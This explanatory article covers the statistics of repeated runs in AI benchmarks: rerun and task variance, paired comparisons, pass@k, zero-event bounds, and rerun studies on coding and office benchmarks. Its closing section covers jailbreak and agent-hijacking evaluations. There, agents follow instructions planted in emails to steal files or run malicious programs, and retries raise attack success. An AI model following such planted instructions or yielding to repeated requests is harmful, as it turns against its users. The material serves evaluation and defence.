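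These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, lower than in many studies that sample repeatedly. A higher temperature or more problems of medium difficulty would raise the ceiling. The study also covered only programs written in a single pass. Repeated runs may be more useful for evaluating agents, whose scores can move by several points between runs.

The best number of runs also depends on costs. If new tasks were free, an evaluator with a fixed budget should run each task once and keep adding tasks. But a good task can cost far more than a run, because someone has to write it and check the solution. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues derive an optimum of

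K = √( (average of p(1 − p) × cost of a task) / (task variance × cost of a run) ).

With their data, the optimal number of runs per task is 0.53 times the square root of the cost ratio. If a task costs as much as a hundred runs, that is about five. The exact number matters little, since doing five runs when sixteen would be optimal makes the interval only 1.3% wider.

They conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark is to estimate the two variances, and suggest a pilot with two or three runs per problem. Such a pilot gives only a rough estimate. When they estimated the ceiling from two or three runs on half the problems and checked it against the other half, the average error was 0.18 to 0.27, which is large when the typical ceiling is only 0.34 above 1.

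### Comparing two models

Repetition can be far more valuable when comparing two models. If both attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each task and analyse the differences. Much of the task variance then cancels, because tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends the method wherever possible.

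Comparing the agent from the earlier example with a second agent shows the effect. The second agent also always solves the 80 easy tasks and never solves the 60 hard ones, but it solves each of the other 60 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. Its expected score is 58%, three points higher than the first agent's.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference, 1 run per task | Standard error of the difference, 5 runs per task |
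|---|---|---|
| Overall scores only | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Differences on each task | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |

Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The three-point difference is likely to exceed that threshold only with both pairing and repetition. Pairing removes nearly all the task variance, and most of the remaining variance is random variation between runs, which repetition can reduce.

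Wang found that this situation is typical. He compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and settings, and in most paired comparisons rerun noise exceeded task noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error due to the choice of tasks was usually less than half of the error due to sampling. He also estimated how large a difference between two typical models has to be to count as significant on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 tasks:

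| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run per task | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run per task | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

Paired comparisons and repeated runs don't always separate models. Zhou and colleagues used both, with five runs per problem, but couldn't reliably rank 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard. Their low temperature may partly explain this. On CRUXEval, a test of code comprehension, Wang found that rerun noise dominated at temperature 0.8 but task noise dominated at 0.2. Some of the neighbouring models may also be about equally good.

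Miller recommends calculating in advance what difference a test can detect. The number of tasks required for a paired comparison is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the true differences + rerun variance of each model / its number of runs) / d²,

where the brackets contain one rerun term for each model and d is the difference to be detected. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With no rerun variance and a variance of 1/9 between tasks, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 tasks. In another of his examples, with 198 tasks, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8.

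### Tasks that share a source

The formulas so far treat tasks as independent draws, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all ten wrong, so they provide less information than ten questions about different passages. For groups of m tasks whose success probabilities have a correlation of ρ within a group, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly

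√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0, the grouping makes no difference, and if ρ is 1, each group counts as a single task. Repeated runs of one task also form a group, so pooling them gives the wrong answer for the wider class of tasks.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the results. On data from Anthropic's models, the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and raised it by about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

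Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many versions of school maths problems by filling in templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten versions each, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals hardly changed in width, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

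The effect was milder on SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real bugs from 12 code repositories. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of from the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Qiu calculated that those 40 tasks gave the same precision as about 26 random ones.

Correcting for groups after the fact doesn't work if there are only a few of them. Qiu calculated intervals by resampling whole repositories. With two repositories, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because such a test contains no information about how much repositories differ. Estimating the correlation from results outside the test worked much better. For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the published results of other systems, and for GSM-Symbolic, the same model's answers to problems based on 15 other questions.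 Intervals widened this way contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

### Small tests

Evaluators usually calculate a 95% confidence interval as the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues object that many important benchmarks are too small for this approximation. AIME, for instance, has only 15 problems per exam.

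The failures are obvious when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model solves 20 tasks out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it solves 19, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

To see whether the problem went beyond such extreme cases, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1, generated 200 sets of results for each rate and test size, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results repeatedly to estimate how much the score varies, also performed poorly.

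They recommend two alternatives for a single model with independent questions. The Wilson interval includes every success rate compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that each rate implies. For 20 successes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian method starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and updates on the results. With c successes in n tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c), and its middle 95% also starts at 84% for 20 out of 20. For comparisons and grouped questions, they favour Bayesian models that explicitly represent the pairing or grouping.

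The simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian method because the researchers drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees that its intervals will be right on average. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. They accept that normal intervals work well with thousands of questions, so their disagreement with Miller is mostly about small tests.

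The simple Wilson and Bayesian formulas assume one independent result per task. An evaluator who runs each of 20 tasks five times therefore can't treat the 100 results as independent if the claim is about a wider class of tasks. Zhou and colleagues simulated tests with 99 problems and five runs of each. Wilson intervals based on all the pooled runs contained the true average for the wider class only 60% to 72% of the time, while normal intervals based on the average for each problem contained it 93% to 95% of the time. At that size, pooling the runs caused a much larger error than using the normal approximation.

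### At least one success, or all successes

For some purposes the average success rate is the wrong measure. A programmer who can test ten suggested solutions automatically needs only one that works, while a customer who relies on an agent every day needs it to work every time. The first case calls for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second for pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. On a task with a known success probability p,

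pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Evaluators have to estimate pass@k and pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in two of five runs, using the observed success rate of 0.4 for p gives 0.64 for pass@2 and 0.16 for pass^2. On average, this method underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k.

The unbiased method considers every possible group of k runs among the K that the evaluator made. Each group is a fair sample of k attempts, so the share of groups with at least one success is correct on average, and so is the share with nothing but successes. If c of the K runs succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates are

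pass@k = 1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(K, k).

Five runs with two successes and three failures contain ten pairs of runs. Seven pairs include at least one success, so the estimate for pass@2 is 0.7. Only one pair consists of two successes, so the estimate for pass^2 is 0.1. Qiu credits the pass@k estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, which also introduced HumanEval.

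For a whole test, the evaluator should calculate these estimates for each task and then average them. Calculating them from the overall score can give very wrong answers. The agent that always passes 80 tasks, always fails 60 and passes the other 60 half the time has a pass@5 of 69% and a pass^5 of 41%. If it had a 55% chance on every task, the figures would be 98% and 5%. Real models' success rates can vary just as much between tasks. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 59.6% of its runs with the more detailed prompt. It passed all five runs on 47.5% of the problems, compared with the roughly 7.5% expected if every problem had been equally hard.

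The formulas work only if k is no larger than K. A larger k requires an assumption about the tasks on which no run succeeded. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail five times in a row 59% of the time, making the task look impossible, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred attempts. Zhou and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, to the success probabilities and used it to predict pass@k. The predictions had little bias on average, but for pass^5 on a new set of problems they were no more accurate than reusing the rate observed on the old set.

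An evaluator can calculate a standard error for pass@k by treating the estimate for each task as its score and using the spread across tasks, but corrections that work for average scores may fail for pass@k. On the tests with only ten templates, Qiu's widened 95% intervals for pass@16 contained the true value 76% of the time.

### When nothing happens in n runs

Safety evaluators often want to show that a model rarely does something. If they see no instance in n runs, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. A behaviour with probability p in each run stays absent from all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

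upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without an event | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the true rate were higher than the bound, seeing no events in n runs would have had less than a 5% chance. For large n, this one-sided bound is close to 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 runs without an event, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Bowyer and colleagues describe the two-sided version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives an upper limit of 3.6% for a hundred runs.

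The bound applies to whatever the runs sampled. Suppose evaluators run ten prompts ten times each and never see the behaviour. For the average rate over those ten prompts, n is 100 and the bound is 3%. The rate for any one of the prompts could still be as high as 26%, since each had only ten runs. For the average rate over a wider class of prompts, n should also be 10. If one prompt in ten triggered the behaviour every time and the others never did, a random sample of ten prompts would miss it 35% of the time, and rerunning the same ten would not lower that chance.

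### What the formulas assume

All these calculations assume that runs are independent, that the system stays the same and that the scorer is correct.

Runs are not independent if they share a seed, if the server returns a stored response, or if one agent leaves behind files that the next one finds. If a run without an event is replayed identically a hundred times, the upper bound on the event's rate is still 95%, rather than the 3% that a hundred independent runs would support. Dependence can be difficult to detect from outside. Zhou and colleagues submitted the five runs of each problem together in one batch job, and warn that their checks couldn't have detected a gradual change during the job or a link that affected all the runs equally.

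If a provider updates the model halfway through a study, the score averages two systems and may not describe either. If fifty runs came before the update and fifty after, only the later fifty count toward a bound for the new version, and they give 5.8% rather than the 3% from all hundred.

Scorer errors can be random or systematic. LeetCode's judge rejects programs that take too long, and identical code can pass once and fail the next time because its running time varies slightly. Such random errors add to the variance between reruns, so repetition reveals them and averages them out. Systematic errors are harder to notice. If a scorer detects a dangerous behaviour only half the time, a hundred clean runs support an upper bound on its rate of about 6% instead of 3%. If a scorer sometimes accepts wrong answers, pass@k rises with every extra attempt even when the model can't do the task.

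## Repeated runs on capability benchmarks

Several groups have measured rerun variance by repeating whole benchmarks, both with agents and with models that answer exam questions.

### Ten passes through a coding benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models: Alibaba's Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents; and Mistral's much larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the developers' recommended setting. They ran each of the twelve combinations on all 500 tasks ten times. The table shows the mean score and standard deviation across the ten passes.

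| Model and temperature | nano-agent: mean | Standard deviation | R2E-Gym: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4% | 0.7 points | 23.9% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4% | 1.2 points | 22.3% | 1.8 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 points | 34.4% | 1.5 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 points | 19.2% | 1.5 points |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 points | 34.9% | 1.5 points |
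| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8% | 1.6 points | 35.4% | 1.7 points |

The best and worst of ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. That gap tends to grow with the number of passes, so the standard deviation, typically 1.5 points, is a better measure of variation. With that standard deviation, two single passes by the same agent will differ by at least two points about 35% of the time and by at least three points about 16% of the time. The researchers therefore warn that published improvements of two or three points may be noise.

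These figures agree with the formula for rerun variance. With 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies an average p(1 − p) of 0.015² × 500, or about 0.11. The results on individual tasks allow a separate check. For DeepSWE in R2E-Gym at temperature 1, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%, so five runs would give a mixture of successes and failures on 37.4% of the tasks. The chance of a mixture on one task is

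1 − p^5 − (1 − p)^5 = 5x(1 − x), where x = p(1 − p).

An average of 0.374 requires the average of x to be between 0.08 and 0.10, which predicts a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points. The observed value was 1.5. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0.2, the same calculation predicts 1.1 to 1.2, and the observed value was 1.1. Ten passes can only estimate a standard deviation to within about 25%, so both predictions fit. If something had affected whole passes at once, such as a server problem that lasted a day, the scores would probably have varied more.

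Temperature zero didn't make the scores more stable. The standard deviation was the same or higher in all six comparisons, and above 1.5 points in three of them. The increases may be due to chance, but rounding and the environment were clearly enough to make the runs differ. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. An evaluator who chose it for repeatability would have underrated DeepSWE without getting more stable scores.

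Later, in February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the problems they often failed had tests that reject correct solutions. These faults change what a score means, but they don't change how much the scores varied in the study. Some of the faults reduce variation, because an agent that has memorised a solution passes nearly every time, and one whose correct solutions always fail the tests never passes. Others could increase it. If a test accepts one correct fix and rejects another, the result depends on which fix the agent happens to write. The study is therefore good evidence about how much benchmark scores vary, but weaker evidence about how much an agent's real success at fixing bugs varies.

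### How runs diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs token by token. For DeepSWE in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at the recommended temperature and token 32 at zero. Greedy decoding delayed the first difference, which still typically came within the first 1% of the run.

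In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, handles lists that span several pages. In two runs at temperature zero, its first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. It then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked for the relevant code in one file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

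The example shows how a small difference can decide a result, but early divergence alone doesn't explain why results differ. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, yet the average p(1 − p) of 0.11 implies that two runs of the same task have different outcomes only 22% of the time.

The researchers expect longer tasks to show more variance, because small differences have more time to grow. They didn't test this, and pass/fail scores can vary less on longer tasks. If a task is so long that an agent nearly always fails, the variance, p(1 − p), is close to zero.

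*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in business software, such as accounting programs and customer databases. Most tasks took more than a hundred steps in a web browser. The best models completed only 3.8% of the tasks, so their pass/fail results had little room to vary between runs. But agents also earned partial credit for each requirement they met, and these scores sometimes varied widely. In three runs of a task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of the 28 available points. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 80%, 70% and 10% on an expense claim.

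Shi and colleagues picked these cases to make a point, so they aren't typical. More representatively, for four models, the best of three attempts at a task scored about eight points higher on average than a single attempt. Three runs are also too few to support the researchers' suggestion that Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, which scored 10% on the expense claim all three times, failed for a deterministic reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10% twice and then 70%. A model that gets the low score two thirds of the time, as Gemini did, would get it in all three runs about 30% of the time.

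### Stable totals and unstable answers

Differences between runs are easy to miss on a large test because random gains and losses on individual questions mostly cancel out in the total score. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) gave models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and called an answer consistent if the model picked the same option at least nine times. The table shows some of their results on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test.

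| Model | Temperature | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Questions with consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 59.0% | 0.4 points | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 42.8% | 0.6 points | 11% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 46.5% | 0.3 points | 34% |
| Granite 3.1 8B base | 1.0 | 46.2% | 0.7 points | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 94% |

At temperature 1, Llama 3 8B gave consistent answers to only about one question in nine, yet its total score changed little between runs. DeepSeek and Granite had almost equal scores, but DeepSeek answered three times as many questions consistently. The small standard deviations are expected on a long test. On MedQA, a 1,273-question medical exam that the researchers also used, a model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would have a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points.

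One pass may therefore be enough to measure a model's average accuracy on such a test. But the average doesn't show how often the model's answers change between runs, which matters in a customer service chatbot, where two customers with the same question should get the same answer. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. On MedQA at temperature 0.3, the medical model BioMistral 7B was consistent on 75% of the questions, but only about a third of those answers were right.

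The researchers treat nine matching answers out of ten as equivalent to 99% reliability, but a model that picks an option only 90% of the time will meet that threshold in 74% of cases. The true level of consistency may therefore be even lower than the table suggests. The three larger models they tested were much more consistent than the small ones. That may not be due to size alone, since the researchers point out that larger models are more likely to have memorised the questions.

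It is easy to tell whether two multiple-choice answers are the same, but harder in open-ended data science, where an answer may include numbers, charts and code. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a method for such tasks that runs each prompt about a hundred times and records how often the model finishes the task, gets the right result and writes code that runs.

Averaging several kinds of score can hide instability, just as averaging over many questions can. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that the software company Explyt uses to check its coding assistant. The agent goes through each of 16 scenarios with two simulated users, one neutral and one rude. Automatic checks decide whether the agent completed the task, and an LLM judge scores five other qualities, such as how well the agent followed instructions. The overall quality index is the average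 of the judge's five scores and the pass rate on the automatic checks.

The company ran one model, GLM-5.1, through the benchmark five times. The index averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But of the 32 combinations of scenario and user, 15 passed the automatic checks every time, one never passed, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

Podivilov and colleagues see the small standard deviation as a sign that a compact benchmark can be stable, which is true of the index but less true of its parts. The results for the 32 combinations imply an average p(1 − p) of about 0.13, which gives the pass rate a standard deviation of about six points in a single pass. The index varies much less because the pass rate makes up only a sixth of it. A developer using the benchmark to check whether a new version completes more tasks would therefore need several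 passes, even though one seems enough for the index.

### Rankings and the number of runs

Leaderboards often rely on single runs, as Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Repetitions Matter?*. Whether this is a problem depends on how far apart the models' scores are. With the R2E-Gym scaffold and their recommended temperatures, Devstral-2 averaged 34.9% and DeepSWE 34.4%, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If those averages are exactly right, DeepSWE would score higher in about 41% of comparisons based on one run each. Switching the scaffold to nano-agent affected the comparison far more than rerunning the models would. Devstral-2 led by 32 points there, a gap that variation between runs could not plausibly reverse.

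The AgentLens leaderboard has 17 entries, nearly all based on a single pass. If every entry has the same standard deviation as GLM-5.1, seven of the 16 gaps between adjacent entries are too small to be statistically significant.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and calculating the number of runs in advance. They also suggest reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside the average. For a standard deviation of σ between passes and a true difference of d between two agents, the number of passes each agent needs is

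2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / d)².

With σ at 1.5 points, this gives:

| Difference to detect | Passes per agent |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 1 point | 36 |

These numbers apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks. A benchmark of 100 similar tasks would have five times the rerun variance and would need about five times as many passes. The calculation also leaves out task variance, so it applies only to claims about these particular tasks.

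Few runs are enough when the differences of interest are large, as in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025). Cunha and Macedo asked GPT-5 to write 258 tests in a language for describing software designs. The tests covered 43 requirements, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses", with three examples that satisfied each requirement and three that broke it. GPT-5 attempted the whole set three times, and between 95% and 97% of the tests were valid each time. For 33 requirements, the number of valid tests was the same in every attempt. Cunha and Macedo conclude that nondeterminism doesn't seem to affect GPT-5's overall effectiveness much.

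The standard deviations are similar to those Bjarnason and colleagues found, although the result seems to be the opposite of theirs. The difference lies in the size of the effects under study. GPT-5's three scores had a standard deviation of about one point. The share of valid tests was 96% when the prompt contained several worked examples, 79% with one example and 46% with none. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81% with the best prompt. Rerun noise of about a point can't explain gaps of 15 points or more.

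The other prompts and models had only one attempt each, so their noise is unknown, but it has an upper bound. In the worst case, the six tests for a requirement would always be all valid or all invalid, leaving only 43 independent results. The 17-point difference between 96% and 79% would then have a standard error of about seven points and would still be significant.

GPT-5's high success rate also limited the variation between runs, because the average of p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.04 when 96% of tests are valid. Some of its mistakes were also the same in every run. One requirement said that a professor can't teach colleagues, meaning professors who teach a course together. In all three attempts, GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean any other professor. More runs would have repeated this mistake, so the researchers learned more from reading the invalid tests than they would have from generating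 more tests.

### Variation in the environment

Repeated runs on one setup can't reveal an error that affects all of them equally. An agent's score depends partly on the machine where it runs its commands, and an evaluator may use the same machine settings in every run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that these settings can change coding scores by several points, which is sometimes more than the gap between the top models. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six allocations of computing resources. ZenML's summary of the experiment, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), reports a six-point difference in score between the smallest and largest allocations.

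Extra resources helped in two ways. If an agent has exactly the memory that a task specifies, a brief spike in use can end the run, whether or not the agent was on its way to a solution. Allocations of up to three times the specification mainly prevented these failures, while larger ones let agents solve tasks that they couldn't solve before. Evaluators should eliminate premature failures, which are measurement errors. But because larger allocations make more tasks solvable, the resource limit is part of the task, like a time limit in an exam, and no single setting gives an agent's true score. Evaluators have to choose a limit, publish it and apply it to every model. *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, a set of notes, recommends scepticism about differences below three points when the configuration is undocumented.

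Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmark results, says that Terminal-Bench scores are generally averages over several passes. Averaging doesn't correct for a machine with too little memory, because the shortage affects every pass. For version 4.0, the developers of Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then looking for a reasonable limit that didn't affect the final scores. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

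The company that hosts a model can have a similar effect. In AgentLens, GLM-5.1 scored 67.3 on Explyt's own servers and 60.6 through OpenRouter. The OpenRouter score comes from a single pass, but the gap is about seven times the standard deviation between passes. Kimi K2.6 came last with 28.1, which AgentLens attributes to a fault in how OpenRouter handled the model's tool calls. When the calls went through in the right format, the model usually used the tools successfully.

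The scorer can also favour some systems over others. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same runs by agents based on those two models. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18%, each preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5%, each preferred the other agent.

It is harder to tell how much of the ordinary variation between runs comes from the environment. Shi and colleagues argue that their environment can't have contributed, because they restored the business software to the same state before each run. This prevents files or records left by one run from affecting the next, but a page may still load more slowly or a request may time out. An LLM also judged whether some of the requirements were met, and its verdicts may vary. Random sampling by the model is the most likely cause of such large swings, but restoring the software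 isn't enough to prove it.

With deterministic serving, an evaluator could fix the seed and rerun the agent in the live environment. Any difference between the runs would then have to start in the environment. Comparing this variation with the variation across seeds would show roughly how much the model's sampling adds.

With a hosted model, evaluators can at least record why each run ended and score the saved results a second time. Explyt records the reason in AgentLens. In one weekly check, this helped the company trace a drop in quality to its own software, which had crashed when simultaneous tool calls interfered with each other.

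## Repeated attempts in security and refusal tests

An attacker who can retry needs to succeed only once. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. Security evaluators therefore need to know whether an attack works within the number of attempts an attacker can make.

The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the situation. A company can suspend a customer who keeps sending harmful requests, but it can't stop someone who has downloaded an open model from repeating a request a million times. If an attacker hides instructions on a web page, every agent that reads the page gives the attacker another attempt.

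Evaluators run two main kinds of test. In a refusal test, they ask the model for something harmful and check whether it refuses. A method of getting past the refusal is called a jailbreak. In a hijacking test, they plant malicious instructions in something an agent reads while working for a user, such as an email, and check whether the agent follows them. Both kinds of test usually produce an attack success rate.

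### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate means little unless the evaluator says what it counts and how many attempts they made. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, and the model complies exactly once with each of ten requests. The attack succeeded in 0.2% of attempts but on 20% of requests, and researchers call both figures the attack success rate.

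*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that counts a request as a success if any of up to K responses is harmful. The resulting success rate is the attacker's version of pass@k, so it rises with K even if the attack gets no better.

Comparisons between attacks can be badly misleading when one attack gets more attempts than the other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The older method generated one response per request, while the new one generated 392, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The new method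 may still be better, but this comparison can't establish that.

In one test of what an attacker can achieve by just repeating a request, 160 unaltered requests were each sent to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which used a different scorer, the best method scored 88% on the same model and most scored below 60%. To count as effective, an attack given 50 tries should therefore succeed more often than the plain request given 50 tries. However, the 83% figure overstates the danger because many of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as one asking how to use adult dating apps.

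Changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tried two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with the same 50 requests. One used a single response per request and scored 32%, and the other searched through up to 25 responses and scored 64%. When both could use up to five, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. Both gaps are more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers also cut the second attack from five parallel searches to one, so the smaller budget may not be the only reason it did worse. They recommend reporting success at several budgets, which would show readers where the ranking changes.

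### Why retries help less than a simple formula predicts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the effect of retries on attacks against AI agents in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The attacks tried to make the agent do five things its user hadn't asked for, ranging from emailing a stranger an innocuous message to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25.

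That increase is much smaller than the formula for independent attempts predicts. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, and the success rate after 25 attempts would be almost 100%. So the attacks must have had different success probabilities. For example, if a fifth of them never worked and the rest worked 71% of the time, the average success rate would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25.

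CAISI's results for the individual tasks support this explanation, since some tasks had success rates well above 57% and others well below. The average also combined tasks of very different severity. Making the agent download and run a malicious program worked often and could allow many further attacks. Large-scale data theft worked less often but would do far more damage than a stray email.

Many other mixtures fit the same two numbers as the example above but imply different success rates with more attempts. In the example, nearly all the gain comes in the first three attempts, and further retries are useless. If the attacks that failed instead had a 2% chance of success on each attempt, most of them would succeed within another hundred attempts. To predict what happens with more attempts, an evaluator has to estimate how the success probabilities are distributed.

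Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a beta distribution, the same flexible curve that other researchers have fitted to programming scores. For large N, their model says that the share of requests that survive N attempts is proportional to

N^(−α),

where α is a parameter of the fitted curve. If α is small, many requests have success probabilities close to zero, and retries help slowly. With α = 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the share of surviving requests. With α = 0.4, halving it takes nearly six times as many attempts.

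To predict the result of N attempts from n, the researchers use

success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α.

If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% within 1,000 attempts. In their tests, such predictions missed the measured rate by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another with a single attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

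The model uses a beta distribution, which gives no request a success probability of exactly zero, so the formula predicts that every request will succeed eventually. This assumption matters for safety claims because a hundred failures aren't enough to tell whether a request never works or works once in 100,000 attempts. The formula is therefore more trustworthy for a tenfold extrapolation, which the researchers checked, than for a claim about unlimited attempts. It also predicts what the scorer will label as harmful, so any scorer mistakes carry over into the predictions.

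Differences between requests also explain how a sampling setting can look harmless in a single-attempt test and still help an attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings, using two Llama 2 models. The average success rate for one response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because some requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. For example, two requests might have success probabilities of 40% and zero at a low temperature, and 35% and 5% at a higher one. The average is 20% at both temperatures, but the expected share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 attempts rises from 50% to 96%.

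### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models switch between refusing and complying when given the same harmful request repeatedly without a jailbreak. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. An LLM judge labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

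A prompt "flipped" if its responses didn't all get the same label. With five responses per prompt, the average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Across all 20 responses, it was 24.9%. Flip rates, like attack success rates, depend on the number of attempts, because each extra response is another chance for a different label.

Many of the flips were only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the overall flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Larsen also examined Llama 3.1 8B more closely and found that its responses to copyright requests were by far the least stable. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of the copyright prompts, while at least 16 agreed for all 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen suggests that models are least consistent when it is debatable whether a request is harmful.

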